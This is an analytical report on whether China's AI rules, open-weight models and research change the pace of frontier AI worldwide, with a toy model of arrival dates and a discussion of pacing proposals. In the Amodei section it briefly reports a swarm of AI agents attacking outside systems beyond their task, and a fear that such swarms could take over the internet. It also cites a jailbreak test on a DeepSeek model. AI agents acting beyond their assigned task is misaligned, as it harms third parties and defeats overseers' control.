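# How much Chinese AI regulation affects the global pace of AI development

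## How one country's rules can change the speed of AI everywhere

China was among the first countries to write binding national rules for AI. Since 2021 its regulators have issued measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and chatbots, while the government also works to build a strong domestic AI industry. But the most capable AI systems have so far come from American companies, so researchers and officials disagree about whether Chinese rules affect how fast AI advances elsewhere. This matters to a government considering slowing its own developers, because it wants to know what its rival will do in the meantime.

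The frontier is the most capable AI systems in the world at a given time. The country whose developers hold the frontier is the leader, and the country next behind is the follower. The United States is the leader. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmark results. China is some months behind, and *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) describes it as catching up rapidly even though American-led restrictions prevent it from getting the most advanced chips.

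"Months behind" can refer to either lag or catch-up time. Lag is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. It can be longer than the lag because part of the follower's progress may come from the leader. That part is usually called diffusion, and it includes what the follower gains from the leader's published ideas, model outputs or stolen secrets rather than from its own research. One form of diffusion is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

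### Three meanings of "pace"

The global pace of AI development is how soon the first system anywhere reaches a given capability, regardless of which country it comes from or how many others reach the same point a year later. People who worry about the dangers of very capable AI mostly have this measure in mind, since a dangerous capability exists from the day the first system has it.

A country's rules can change the speed of its own developers without changing the global pace. If a Chinese rule delayed every Chinese laboratory by a year, an American company that was already going to reach a given AI capability first would still reach it on the same date.

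The speed of AI can also mean how fast it spreads into use, meaning how many businesses, researchers and households work with it, and how well. Spread depends on price and access as much as on capability. A cheap model that matches last year's best can put AI into thousands of firms without moving the frontier. Over longer periods, spread affects the frontier because customers' money pays for the next round of research. But a report that Chinese models are winning users in a dozen countries is evidence about spread, and provides little evidence of when the next capability will appear.

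### Rules, industrial policy and American restrictions

Most of China's binding AI rules apply to services that companies offer to the public. They set conditions for a product, such as filing with a government registry of algorithms or labeling synthetic content. A company has to meet these conditions before it launches, but it can keep training models in the meantime. The direct effect is on the release date. Capabilities improve more slowly only if the company loses revenue, staff time or user data that it would have put into the next model.

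A rule on training applies earlier, while a developer is building a model. It can limit, for instance, which data or how much computing power the developer uses, so it can hold back capability itself. China proposed a strict rule of this kind in April 2023, when a draft regulation on generative AI required training data to be "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought that chatbot developers might find this requirement impossible to meet. Regulators soon adopted a much less restrictive version.

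Industrial policy is the state's effort to make the industry grow. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey, finds that China's central government is more active than the US federal government in coordinating the many organisations involved. China often promotes and regulates AI in the same policy. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI, for example, was mainly a programme for encouraging development, but it also contained the timetable for writing regulations. According to a University of Cologne blog post, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that China's approach to regulating AI is distinctive because it ties the law so tightly to industrial policy, and that regulators have used their rules partly to send pro-growth signals since the economy slumped in early 2023.

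If Zhang is right, nobody can infer the effect of the rules from the industry's results. Rapid progress under heavy regulation does not prove that the regulation did not slow the industry, because state support may have outweighed it. Measuring a rule's effect directly would require comparing China with the rule to the same China without it, and researchers can observe only one of the two.

American restrictions also slow Chinese AI development, which makes the effect of Chinese regulation harder to isolate. The main restrictions are export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China by the United States and its allies. American companies also try to block distillation of their models. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*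 (The Business Times, 2026) attributes part of the delay to the barriers against distillation. A new American rule on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres threatened to delay the release further. Such delays would slow measured Chinese progress even though Chinese regulation did not cause them.

### Four routes from Beijing to the rest of the world

Chinese rules on public services have little direct effect on the leading American developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes its models available in China (Fortune, 2026), so neither has a Chinese product that must comply. Chinese rules can have effects abroad through Chinese products, and Sheehan expected them to influence things like the content controls on language models in Indonesia. But that changes how a product behaves, not how soon a more capable one arrives. Any effect on speed must be indirect. It could come through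 less Chinese research for others to build on, less competitive pressure on American companies and officials, fewer cheap open-weight models, or more room for the leader to slow down without being overtaken.

Research is the most straightforward of these. Sheehan described China in 2023 as the world's largest producer of AI research. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives China a 41% share of top papers, while the United States leads in private investment and in notable models, by 50 to 30. If a rule led Chinese laboratories to do or publish less research, developers elsewhere would have fewer ideas to borrow. It is unclear how much this would slow them, because paper counts only measure output, and the work that matters most to a frontier developer may be a small part of that output or may come from its own staff. Regulation can also increase research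 by leading companies to look for new techniques that will satisfy the regulator, an effect Sheehan expected Chinese rules to have.

The competitive pressure on American AI companies depends partly on what Americans believe about China. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that Chinese advances have intensified the pressure on American rivals and left American AI policy at a crossroads. A Chinese rule that visibly held Chinese companies back could relieve some of this pressure, giving American companies one less reason to hurry and American officials one less reason not to regulate them. American developers would still face pressure from one another.

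Chinese regulation can also give American officials a reason to regulate. When Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, announced plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules. A strict Chinese rule might therefore slow American developers in two ways. It could ease American fears of competition from China while adding to fears that China will set the rules for AI. Both effects depend on American politics, so they are hard to predict and even harder to measure.

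Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Chinese developers release many such models, and according to Stanford HAI, users around the world, including in the United States, have increasingly adopted them. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these Chinese models give OpenAI and Anthropic cheaper competitors, which customers can adapt and run on their own machines. A Chinese rule that cut off the supply would first slow the adoption of AI. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and it expected costs to rise for many businesses.

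In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which could affect this supply. The draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed, according to PBS News in *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). But the exemptions are broad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover anything already public in a paper or an open-source release. New open-source releases would get simplified licences, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic. On these terms, the draft would let officials see what leaves the country and stop it later, but it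 would do little to reduce exports now.

Even a complete stop to open-weight releases would probably matter less at the frontier than in the wider market. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a frontier company would gain little capability from downloading one. University groups and small companies have more to lose, but their loss would slow frontier development only to the extent that it draws on their work.

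The remaining route depends on whether the leader chooses to slow down, which it has not yet decided. Some researchers want governments to practise pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI above a given capability level. This restraint can be unilateral, where one country slows down without a matching commitment from its rival, or coordinated, where rivals slow down together, usually with some means of checking on each other. A leader that acts alone can delay only until the follower catches up. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, treats the American lead as time in which the United States could slow down, speeding up again if China came close to overtaking it. The group puts the lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year.

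A Chinese rule that slowed Chinese developers would give the United States more time to slow down without losing its lead. The rule would slow the global pace only if the United States used that time. If the American government didn't want to slow down, the rule would just widen the American lead.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose that without regulatory delays, the leader would reach some capability in month 24 and the follower in month 31. Now suppose a rule delays developers in China, the United States, or both by 12 months.

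| Who is 12 months late | United States arrives | China arrives | First arrival anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | month 24 | month 31 | month 24 |
| China only | month 24 | month 43 | month 24 |
| United States only | month 36 | month 31 | month 31 |
| Both | month 36 | month 43 | month 36 |

The last column is the global pace, and it is always the smaller of the two dates before it. If *a* stands for the American delay in months and *c* for the Chinese delay, then

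first arrival = min(24 + *a*, 31 + *c*).

If *a* is zero, the first arrival stays at month 24 no matter how large *c* is. Even if China banned AI research and its developers stopped work entirely, the date would not change. A twelve-month delay in the United States alone moves the date by only seven months, because China arrives in month 31.

Chinese restraint delays the first arrival only if the United States also holds back. If the United States delays by 12 months, the Chinese delay moves the first arrival back five months, from month 31 to month 36. A Chinese delay of just five months would have the same effect, since both countries would then arrive in month 36. If the United States delayed by only six months, it would still arrive first, in month 30, whatever China did. In general, the follower's rules affect the first arrival only when the leader's delay is longer than its lead.

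The same formula covers policies that speed China up. If industrial policy brought the Chinese date forward by eight months, to month 23, China would become the leader and the first arrival worldwide would come one month earlier. A gain of less than seven months would not change the date of the first arrival.

The example assumes that neither country depends on the other, but there are reasons to doubt this for both. If American developers rely on Chinese research, or hurry because of Chinese competition, a delay in China alone would push the first arrival somewhat past month 24. If Chinese developers rely on American models, a delay in the United States would also slow China, and the first arrival would come later than month 31. The AI Futures Project expects a US delay to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to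 steal. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that Chinese organisations train their own models on the output of American ones. The greater this dependence, the further the real dates would be from those in the table.

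## The view that American developers set the pace and Chinese rules change little

If American companies build every new frontier model, a Chinese rule that delays Chinese models does not hold back the frontier. This view assumes only that an American company would reach the next capability first anyway, and that events in China have little influence on when it does. Someone who holds it can still accept that Chinese rules are strict and that Chinese developers are very good.

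There is strong evidence that American developers set the pace. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, an advantage it equates to one to two years of progress.

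In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the Chinese government has chosen to follow American laboratories quickly and cheaply rather than try to lead. Mowshowitz, who admits he has no inside information, expects that switching to leading would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if the United States paused.

### The argument in 2023

The researchers Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made an early statement of the view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. They were answering a common warning in Washington. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or someone else would make faster progress. They argued that China was far behind, relied on foreign research and already regulated its developers more heavily than the United States did.

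According to the essay, Chinese AI researchers said their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Among the models that had attracted attention, WuDao 2.0 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched another, the chatbot Ernie Bot, with only prerecorded examples. Of the Chinese language models whose chips could be identified, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.

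Censorship and regulation made things harder for Chinese developers. They had only crude ways to keep a model off forbidden topics, so a cautious company had to make its chatbot less useful. The three also thought that the April 2023 draft's demand for accurate training data could cause serious trouble. The essay compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream and said they would probably slow down too if innovation slackened elsewhere.

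Several of these premises are out of date. The gap is now months, and Mowshowitz's median guess is six months for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Chinese developers can also train models without Nvidia chips. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, Gul reports, and by the end of June 2026 the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. One model doesn't show that Chinese chips are good enough to train frontier models, but the 2023 count no longer describes the limit of what they can do.

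The regulatory premise also weakened, because Beijing dropped the strictest parts of the April draft within months. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as a cycle that follows the state of the economy and the leadership's confidence in China's technology, with a restrictive "Crackdown Era" that began in 2020. By 2025, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the leaders had regained that confidence. Forecasts of Chinese progress are therefore unreliable if they assume that one year's rules will last.

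The shrinking gap weakens the essay's advice more than it weakens the view about Chinese rules. According to the essay, the United States could regulate without fear of losing its lead, but a six-month lead leaves much less room for delay than a three-year one. The claim that Chinese rules leave the frontier unchanged depends on who is ahead, and that has changed little since 2023.

### Whether China could stop AI by itself

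*Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, a question on the online forum LessWrong, asks whether a sufficiently foresighted and desperate Chinese Communist Party could delay the AI race by at least a few years on its own. One way it suggests this might happen is for China to seize Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

One respondent thinks a permanent pause would be reasonably likely if China's leaders came to see AI as the largest risk they faced and made stopping it their top priority. China buys military equipment for about a third of what the United States pays and dominates drone manufacturing, so this respondent guesses that it could survive a war even after striking every opposing data centre with missiles. Another respondent answers "Definitely not", noting that the United States spent trillions of dollars in Afghanistan, a country with a tiny fraction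 of its wealth, and still could not keep the Taliban from returning to power. This second respondent thinks China has some influence on American opinion through propaganda but can't reliably make the United States change course on anything important.

The Afghan comparison is a good reason to doubt that China could dictate American policy. It has less force against the Taiwan scenario, in which American developers would run short of chips whatever their government decided. Neither reply estimates how long that shortage would delay them. As the view about American leadership would predict, both replies describe ways China could affect the United States, and neither relies on China stopping AI by regulating its own companies.

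### Slowing the world without a treaty

*America First* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States might be able to slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own. The essay appeared during a debate about *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on deliberately slowing AI progress. A common objection was that any slowdown would need a treaty with China, because China would otherwise overtake the United States. The essay points out that this is hard to reconcile with another claim, sometimes made by the same people, that Chinese laboratories advance by copying public American models, since a developer that needs stronger models to copy can't easily overtake them.

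On this view, an agreement among American companies could slow frontier AI development nearly as much as a global one, and would be much faster to reach. Chinese regulation would then matter even less, because the United States wouldn't need Beijing's cooperation.

The essay offers little evidence and describes its idea as speculation without much empirical grounding. It relies on a few social media posts, including a rough estimate by the AI researcher Gavin Leech of where Kimi K3's abilities came from. It acknowledges that copying American outputs does not explain all of those abilities. It calls for measuring the share of any new model from outside the United States that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

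Even if Chinese laboratories get a large share of their progress from American models, the effect of an American slowdown is uncertain. A laboratory that gets half its progress from those models makes the other half itself, so it would slow down but keep advancing, and it could eventually catch up with American developers.

The essay also suggests that American companies could delay the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much. This would preserve the American lead by depriving followers of models to copy. But holding back releases would slow the spread of AI more than the global pace of development, and it would do little to reassure people who fear what a company's most capable unreleased system might do.

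### Research that flows from China to the United States

The best objection to this view is that American developers learn from Chinese ones. If they do, a Chinese rule that reduced research or publication would slow American developers too. *America First* grants that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that have become central to American models, though it doesn't name the techniques. The clearest examples are DeepSeek's techniques for a type of model called a mixture of experts.

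Such a model splits some of its layers into many small networks, called experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a router picks a few experts to process it. This lets the model be very large while using only a small part of itself at a time. Google researchers did much of the early work on this approach. DeepSeek's version, published in 2024, uses smaller experts and adds a shared expert that processes every token.

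A router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the training objective, where it competes with the main goal of predicting text. DeepSeek found a way to do most of the balancing without the penalty. Each expert *i* has a bias *b*ᵢ, which the router adds to that expert's score before it picks the highest scores. During training, the bias changes by a simple rule:

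*b*ᵢ ← *b*ᵢ + *η* × sign(*n̄* − *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens the expert received, *n̄* is the average over all experts, and *η* is a small fixed step. If the average is 100 tokens and an expert received 130, its bias falls by *η* and it becomes slightly less likely to get the next token. DeepSeek's V3 model still uses a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text (*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026).

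At least one American developer, a small company called Arcee, has documented its use of both ideas. According to its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its expert layers follow DeepSeek's design, and two of its smaller models use the balancing rule with one minor adjustment. When the first training runs of its largest model were unstable, Arcee suspected the rule's fixed step, which makes the bias jump back and forth around the right value without settling on it. Arcee then smoothed the updates and published the improved version.

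Nvidia's case is more mixed. Its paper *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open model trained to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, and cites both DeepSeek and an earlier paper by Gloeckle and colleagues for the technique. The extra predictions improve learning. They also make the finished model faster, because it can draft several tokens and check them all in one pass. Nvidia changed the design so that longer drafts are more accurate. Its model accepts an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek's R1.

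The same Nvidia model uses a new method, LatentMoE, which compresses each token's data before sending it to the experts and so makes room for more experts. Three months later, Moonshot announced that Kimi K3 used "Stable LatentMoE", which appears from its name to be a variant of Nvidia's method. Ideas about expert layers have gone from Google to DeepSeek, from DeepSeek to American developers, and apparently from Nvidia back to a Chinese company. It is hard to credit any one country with the resulting progress when developers in both countries borrow so much from each other.

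Chinese laboratories continue to publish methods that any developer can read about and try. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, explain two techniques that Moonshot developed for its recent models. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Kimi Delta Attention replaces much of this comparison with a fixed-size memory, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of a text rather than its square. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, while a standard model passes along only their running sum.

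However, neither Arcee nor Nvidia is at the frontier. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about how they build their models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use DeepSeek's methods or found similar ones first. China's current rules and proposed export controls also place few restrictions on published research.

### What cheap open-weight models do elsewhere

Open-weight models carry Chinese work abroad more directly, but they lower prices less than some headlines suggest. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Mowshowitz calls only modestly cheaper than comparable American models. K3 also uses so many tokens that it cost more to run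 on one puzzle benchmark than Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5. Downloading the weights doesn't avoid the expense, because K3 runs well only on Nvidia systems that cost $4 million to $6 million per rack, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Smaller Chinese models push prices down more.

Researchers use Chinese models heavily. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts almost a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026, though one user can account for many downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) gives a better measure of use in science. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and identified about 157,000 that used a language model in the research. Among the 2026 papers that compared several model families, 62.1% included Qwen, nearly as many as included OpenAI's GPT models. Among papers that used only one family,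 22.0% used Qwen.

However, much of this use is in China. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used Chinese open-weight models. Among those with no visible link to China, only 9.2% did, while 18.5% used open-weight models from other countries. If Beijing cut off the supply, most researchers outside China would lose an option they don't currently rely on, and the others could keep using the weights they already had.

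Cheap open models could even slow progress at the frontier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that they deter investment in AI. A company that spends billions on a new model has to earn the money back, which is harder when customers can soon get something almost as good for less. The argument is plausible, though Ball's employer sells closed models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. Mowshowitz partly agrees but adds that open releases also help other developers catch up and build on one another's work.

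If Ball is right, a Chinese rule against open releases would speed up frontier development by making American models more profitable. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. So far there is little sign that open Chinese models have had a large effect on American investment. DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, but American companies kept building data centres. Mowshowitz recalls that the breakthrough also pushed rival laboratories to release models and features sooner.

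### How large the Chinese contribution is

Nobody appears to have measured how much Chinese research and open models add to the speed of the American frontier. *America First* calls for a metric of the opposite flow, from the US to China, but that doesn't exist yet either. People cite and download Chinese work, but those counts don't measure how much later the next frontier model would have arrived without it.

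A single technique, Attention Residuals, may be worth roughly 1.2 to 2.3 months of progress. Chen and colleagues report that it makes training 1.25 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and the Astral Codex Ten essay equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with 12 to 24 months of progress. If equal ratios of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a factor of 1.25 is worth log(1.25) / log(10), or about 9.7%, of that period.

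Several such techniques together could matter, since the American lead is well under a year. But the figure holds only if a frontier company adopts the method, gets the same benefit in a much larger model and doesn't already have an equivalent, and if no American laboratory would have discovered the method independently. If an American laboratory would have discovered it half a year later, the Chinese paper speeds up only the models that developers train during that half-year.

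## The view that China's course limits how far others can slow down

Chinese policy could affect the pace of frontier AI development even if China contributed no research to it. American companies and officials decide how much they can slow down partly by judging how soon China would overtake them. They could slow down more if Beijing held its developers back, and less if it pushed them forward. This requires only that China follow closely enough that the United States would lose its lead if it delayed for long.

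### Amodei's limit

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI now does so much of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the whole internet. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as intended.

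His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access an employee has, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

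According to Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects that those projects would take risks American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could use the technology to dominate democracies militarily.

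China's progress leaves others little room to slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, well short of the year or two that Amodei would like. Its estimate of China's catch-up time, about a year, would just reach the lower end of that range. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. These measures would help close the gap by lengthening the lead, but they also led China's commerce ministry to denounce the essay.

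An agreement with China could remove the limit, but only if each country could verify that the other was complying. If both promised a one-year delay and one secretly kept working, it would gain up to a year on the other. A government that can't detect cheating therefore has good reason to promise no longer a delay than its lead would already allow.

Anthropic had made the political side of the argument four months earlier in *2028* (2026). The paper predicts that if Chinese laboratories are level with or close behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models quickly and without prudent safety measures, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Anthropic recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, long enough to cover the delay Amodei wants.

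The paper also gives reasons to think frontier AI would be less safe if China led its development. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the claim about pressure is a prediction, and the paper gives no example of an American company skipping a safety test, or a government dropping a rule, because of a Chinese model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

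### American officials in September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the case more starkly a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, saying at an event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects the remark to coming talks between the two countries, so it may have been partly a negotiating position.

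President Donald Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown the day after the essay, saying that the warnings were exaggerated, that the United States was ahead, and that he wanted to keep it there because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He applied the same argument to ordinary legislation, telling CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

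Johnson's claim is much stronger than Amodei's. Amodei wants the government to help slow the industry by up to the length of its lead, while Johnson treats any hasty law as enough to lose that lead. At the end of the month the White House chose self-regulation. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws.

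### What DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 changed

If Chinese progress pushes Americans to hurry, the effect should be easiest to see after a Chinese release that surprised them. Two releases have been large surprises, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both came close enough to the best American models to alarm investors.

Share prices fell both times. An index of chip companies lost about 10% in the week of K3's announcement (InternetUA, *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США*, 2026, summarising a Wall Street Journal report). Market indexes in South Korea and Taiwan closed more than 6% lower on the day of the announcement (ChinaTechNews, *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances*, 2026). One market analyst said estimates of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped by $314 billion (ChinaTechNews,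 *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade*, 2026).

These falls in share prices are poor evidence of a race. Investors sold because they feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips and leave the industry with too many data centres. If they had been right, companies would have built less, and frontier development would probably have slowed.

Companies kept investing after R1. Technology shares recovered when OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. Some of the largest plans predated the alarm over R1, so they were not a response to it. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data centre programme of up to $500 billion, on 21 January. That was one day after R1 came out and six days before the market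 fell, so Stargate must have been planned before R1's release. American companies could still raise money after K3. By late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

The evidence that R1 affected release dates is slightly better. Altman welcomed DeepSeek as a competitor on 27 January 2025 and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later the company released o3-mini, a small model trained to reason through problems. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would be out in about two weeks. Other products may have come out sooner than planned, as Zvi Mowshowitz remembers, but a company can release a finished model early without having developed it any faster. No American company appears to have announced an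 earlier release because of K3.

American law moved in several directions after R1. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety the day R1 came out, but he had promised to do so during his campaign, and most American politicians had not yet heard of R1. In July 2025 his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. California then passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

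Some of the clearest legal reactions were restrictions on Chinese products. Texas and other states barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release, and K3 was released while the United States was debating whether to restrict Chinese models on national security grounds. Such restrictions might protect American companies from competition, but they do not remove the safety rules that apply to those companies.

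Two releases can show only whether sudden news changed American behaviour. Steady worry about China among executives and legislators could have kept investment high and rules weak for years without causing a visible change in January 2025 or July 2026. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that each Chinese success speeds up frontier AI development, but it doesn't show how much constant competition speeds it up.

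### Rivals at home

American companies also race one another, and did so when China was much further behind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Chinese language models were then years behind, so fear of a Chinese product is unlikely to explain Google's hurry.

Commercial incentives have since grown much larger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the present danger on a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to go public. Amodei accepts part of this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that commercial competition "driving a race to the bottom is very real" and that Anthropic also speeds up the field when it is ahead.

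In the invented example from the start of this report, the leading American company arrives in month 24 and China in month 31. Suppose a second American company would arrive in month 25. If only the leader delays by 12 months, the first arrival moves by just one month, to when the second company arrives. If both American companies delay by 12 months, the first arrival moves to month 31, when China arrives.

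| Who is 12 months late | First arrival, China continuing | First arrival, China stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American company only | month 25 | month 25 |
| Both American companies | month 31 | month 36 |

China becomes the limit on how far American companies can slow down only once they have agreed to slow down together or a law makes them. Until then, even if China stopped developing AI altogether, the leading company would have no more room to slow down on its own. Amodei's plan likewise puts an agreement among democracies before one with China.

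A company can still slow down alone if it accepts the commercial cost. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, even though neither China nor Anthropic's American competitors had promised anything in return. He still rejected a longer halt, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### China as a cause and China as a reason

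People can cite China as a reason to develop AI quickly even when it has little to do with their decision. One test is to ask whether they would still oppose slowing down if Chinese AI development stopped. Someone whose only objection is China should say no, and should also welcome a reliable agreement with Beijing.

Amodei does fairly well on this test, because his position would change if China's did. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". Yet he now wants American companies to use their lead to slow down, and to seek an agreement that would let them slow down further.

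It is less clear that Trump's position would change if China slowed down. He thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated, which would give him a reason to oppose a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. In October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He might have doubted that China would keep its word, but if he had wanted to slow down and seen China as the only obstacle, he would have had a strong reason to explore a deal.

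Fear of China also doesn't easily explain how David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, replied when Amodei and Altman spoke of slowing down. He told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. A voluntary delay reduces the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, yet Sacks accepted the voluntary kind. Johnson, who opposed rushed regulation, said he wanted companies to take the lead on safety. Both seem to object to government control at least as much as to lost time.

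Bessent competed with China but also pursued some diplomacy. A week after his warning, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. By November, he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue he described included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

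An argument can affect frontier AI development even if the people making it don't fully believe it. If Johnson's warning persuades enough members of Congress to vote against a bill, fear of China has helped to stop the bill, whatever Johnson's motives are. But the Senate's vote in 2025 shows that the warning doesn't always persuade legislators. Its effect also depends on what they believe about China, which may be out of date or wrong.

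### How much a safety rule would cost

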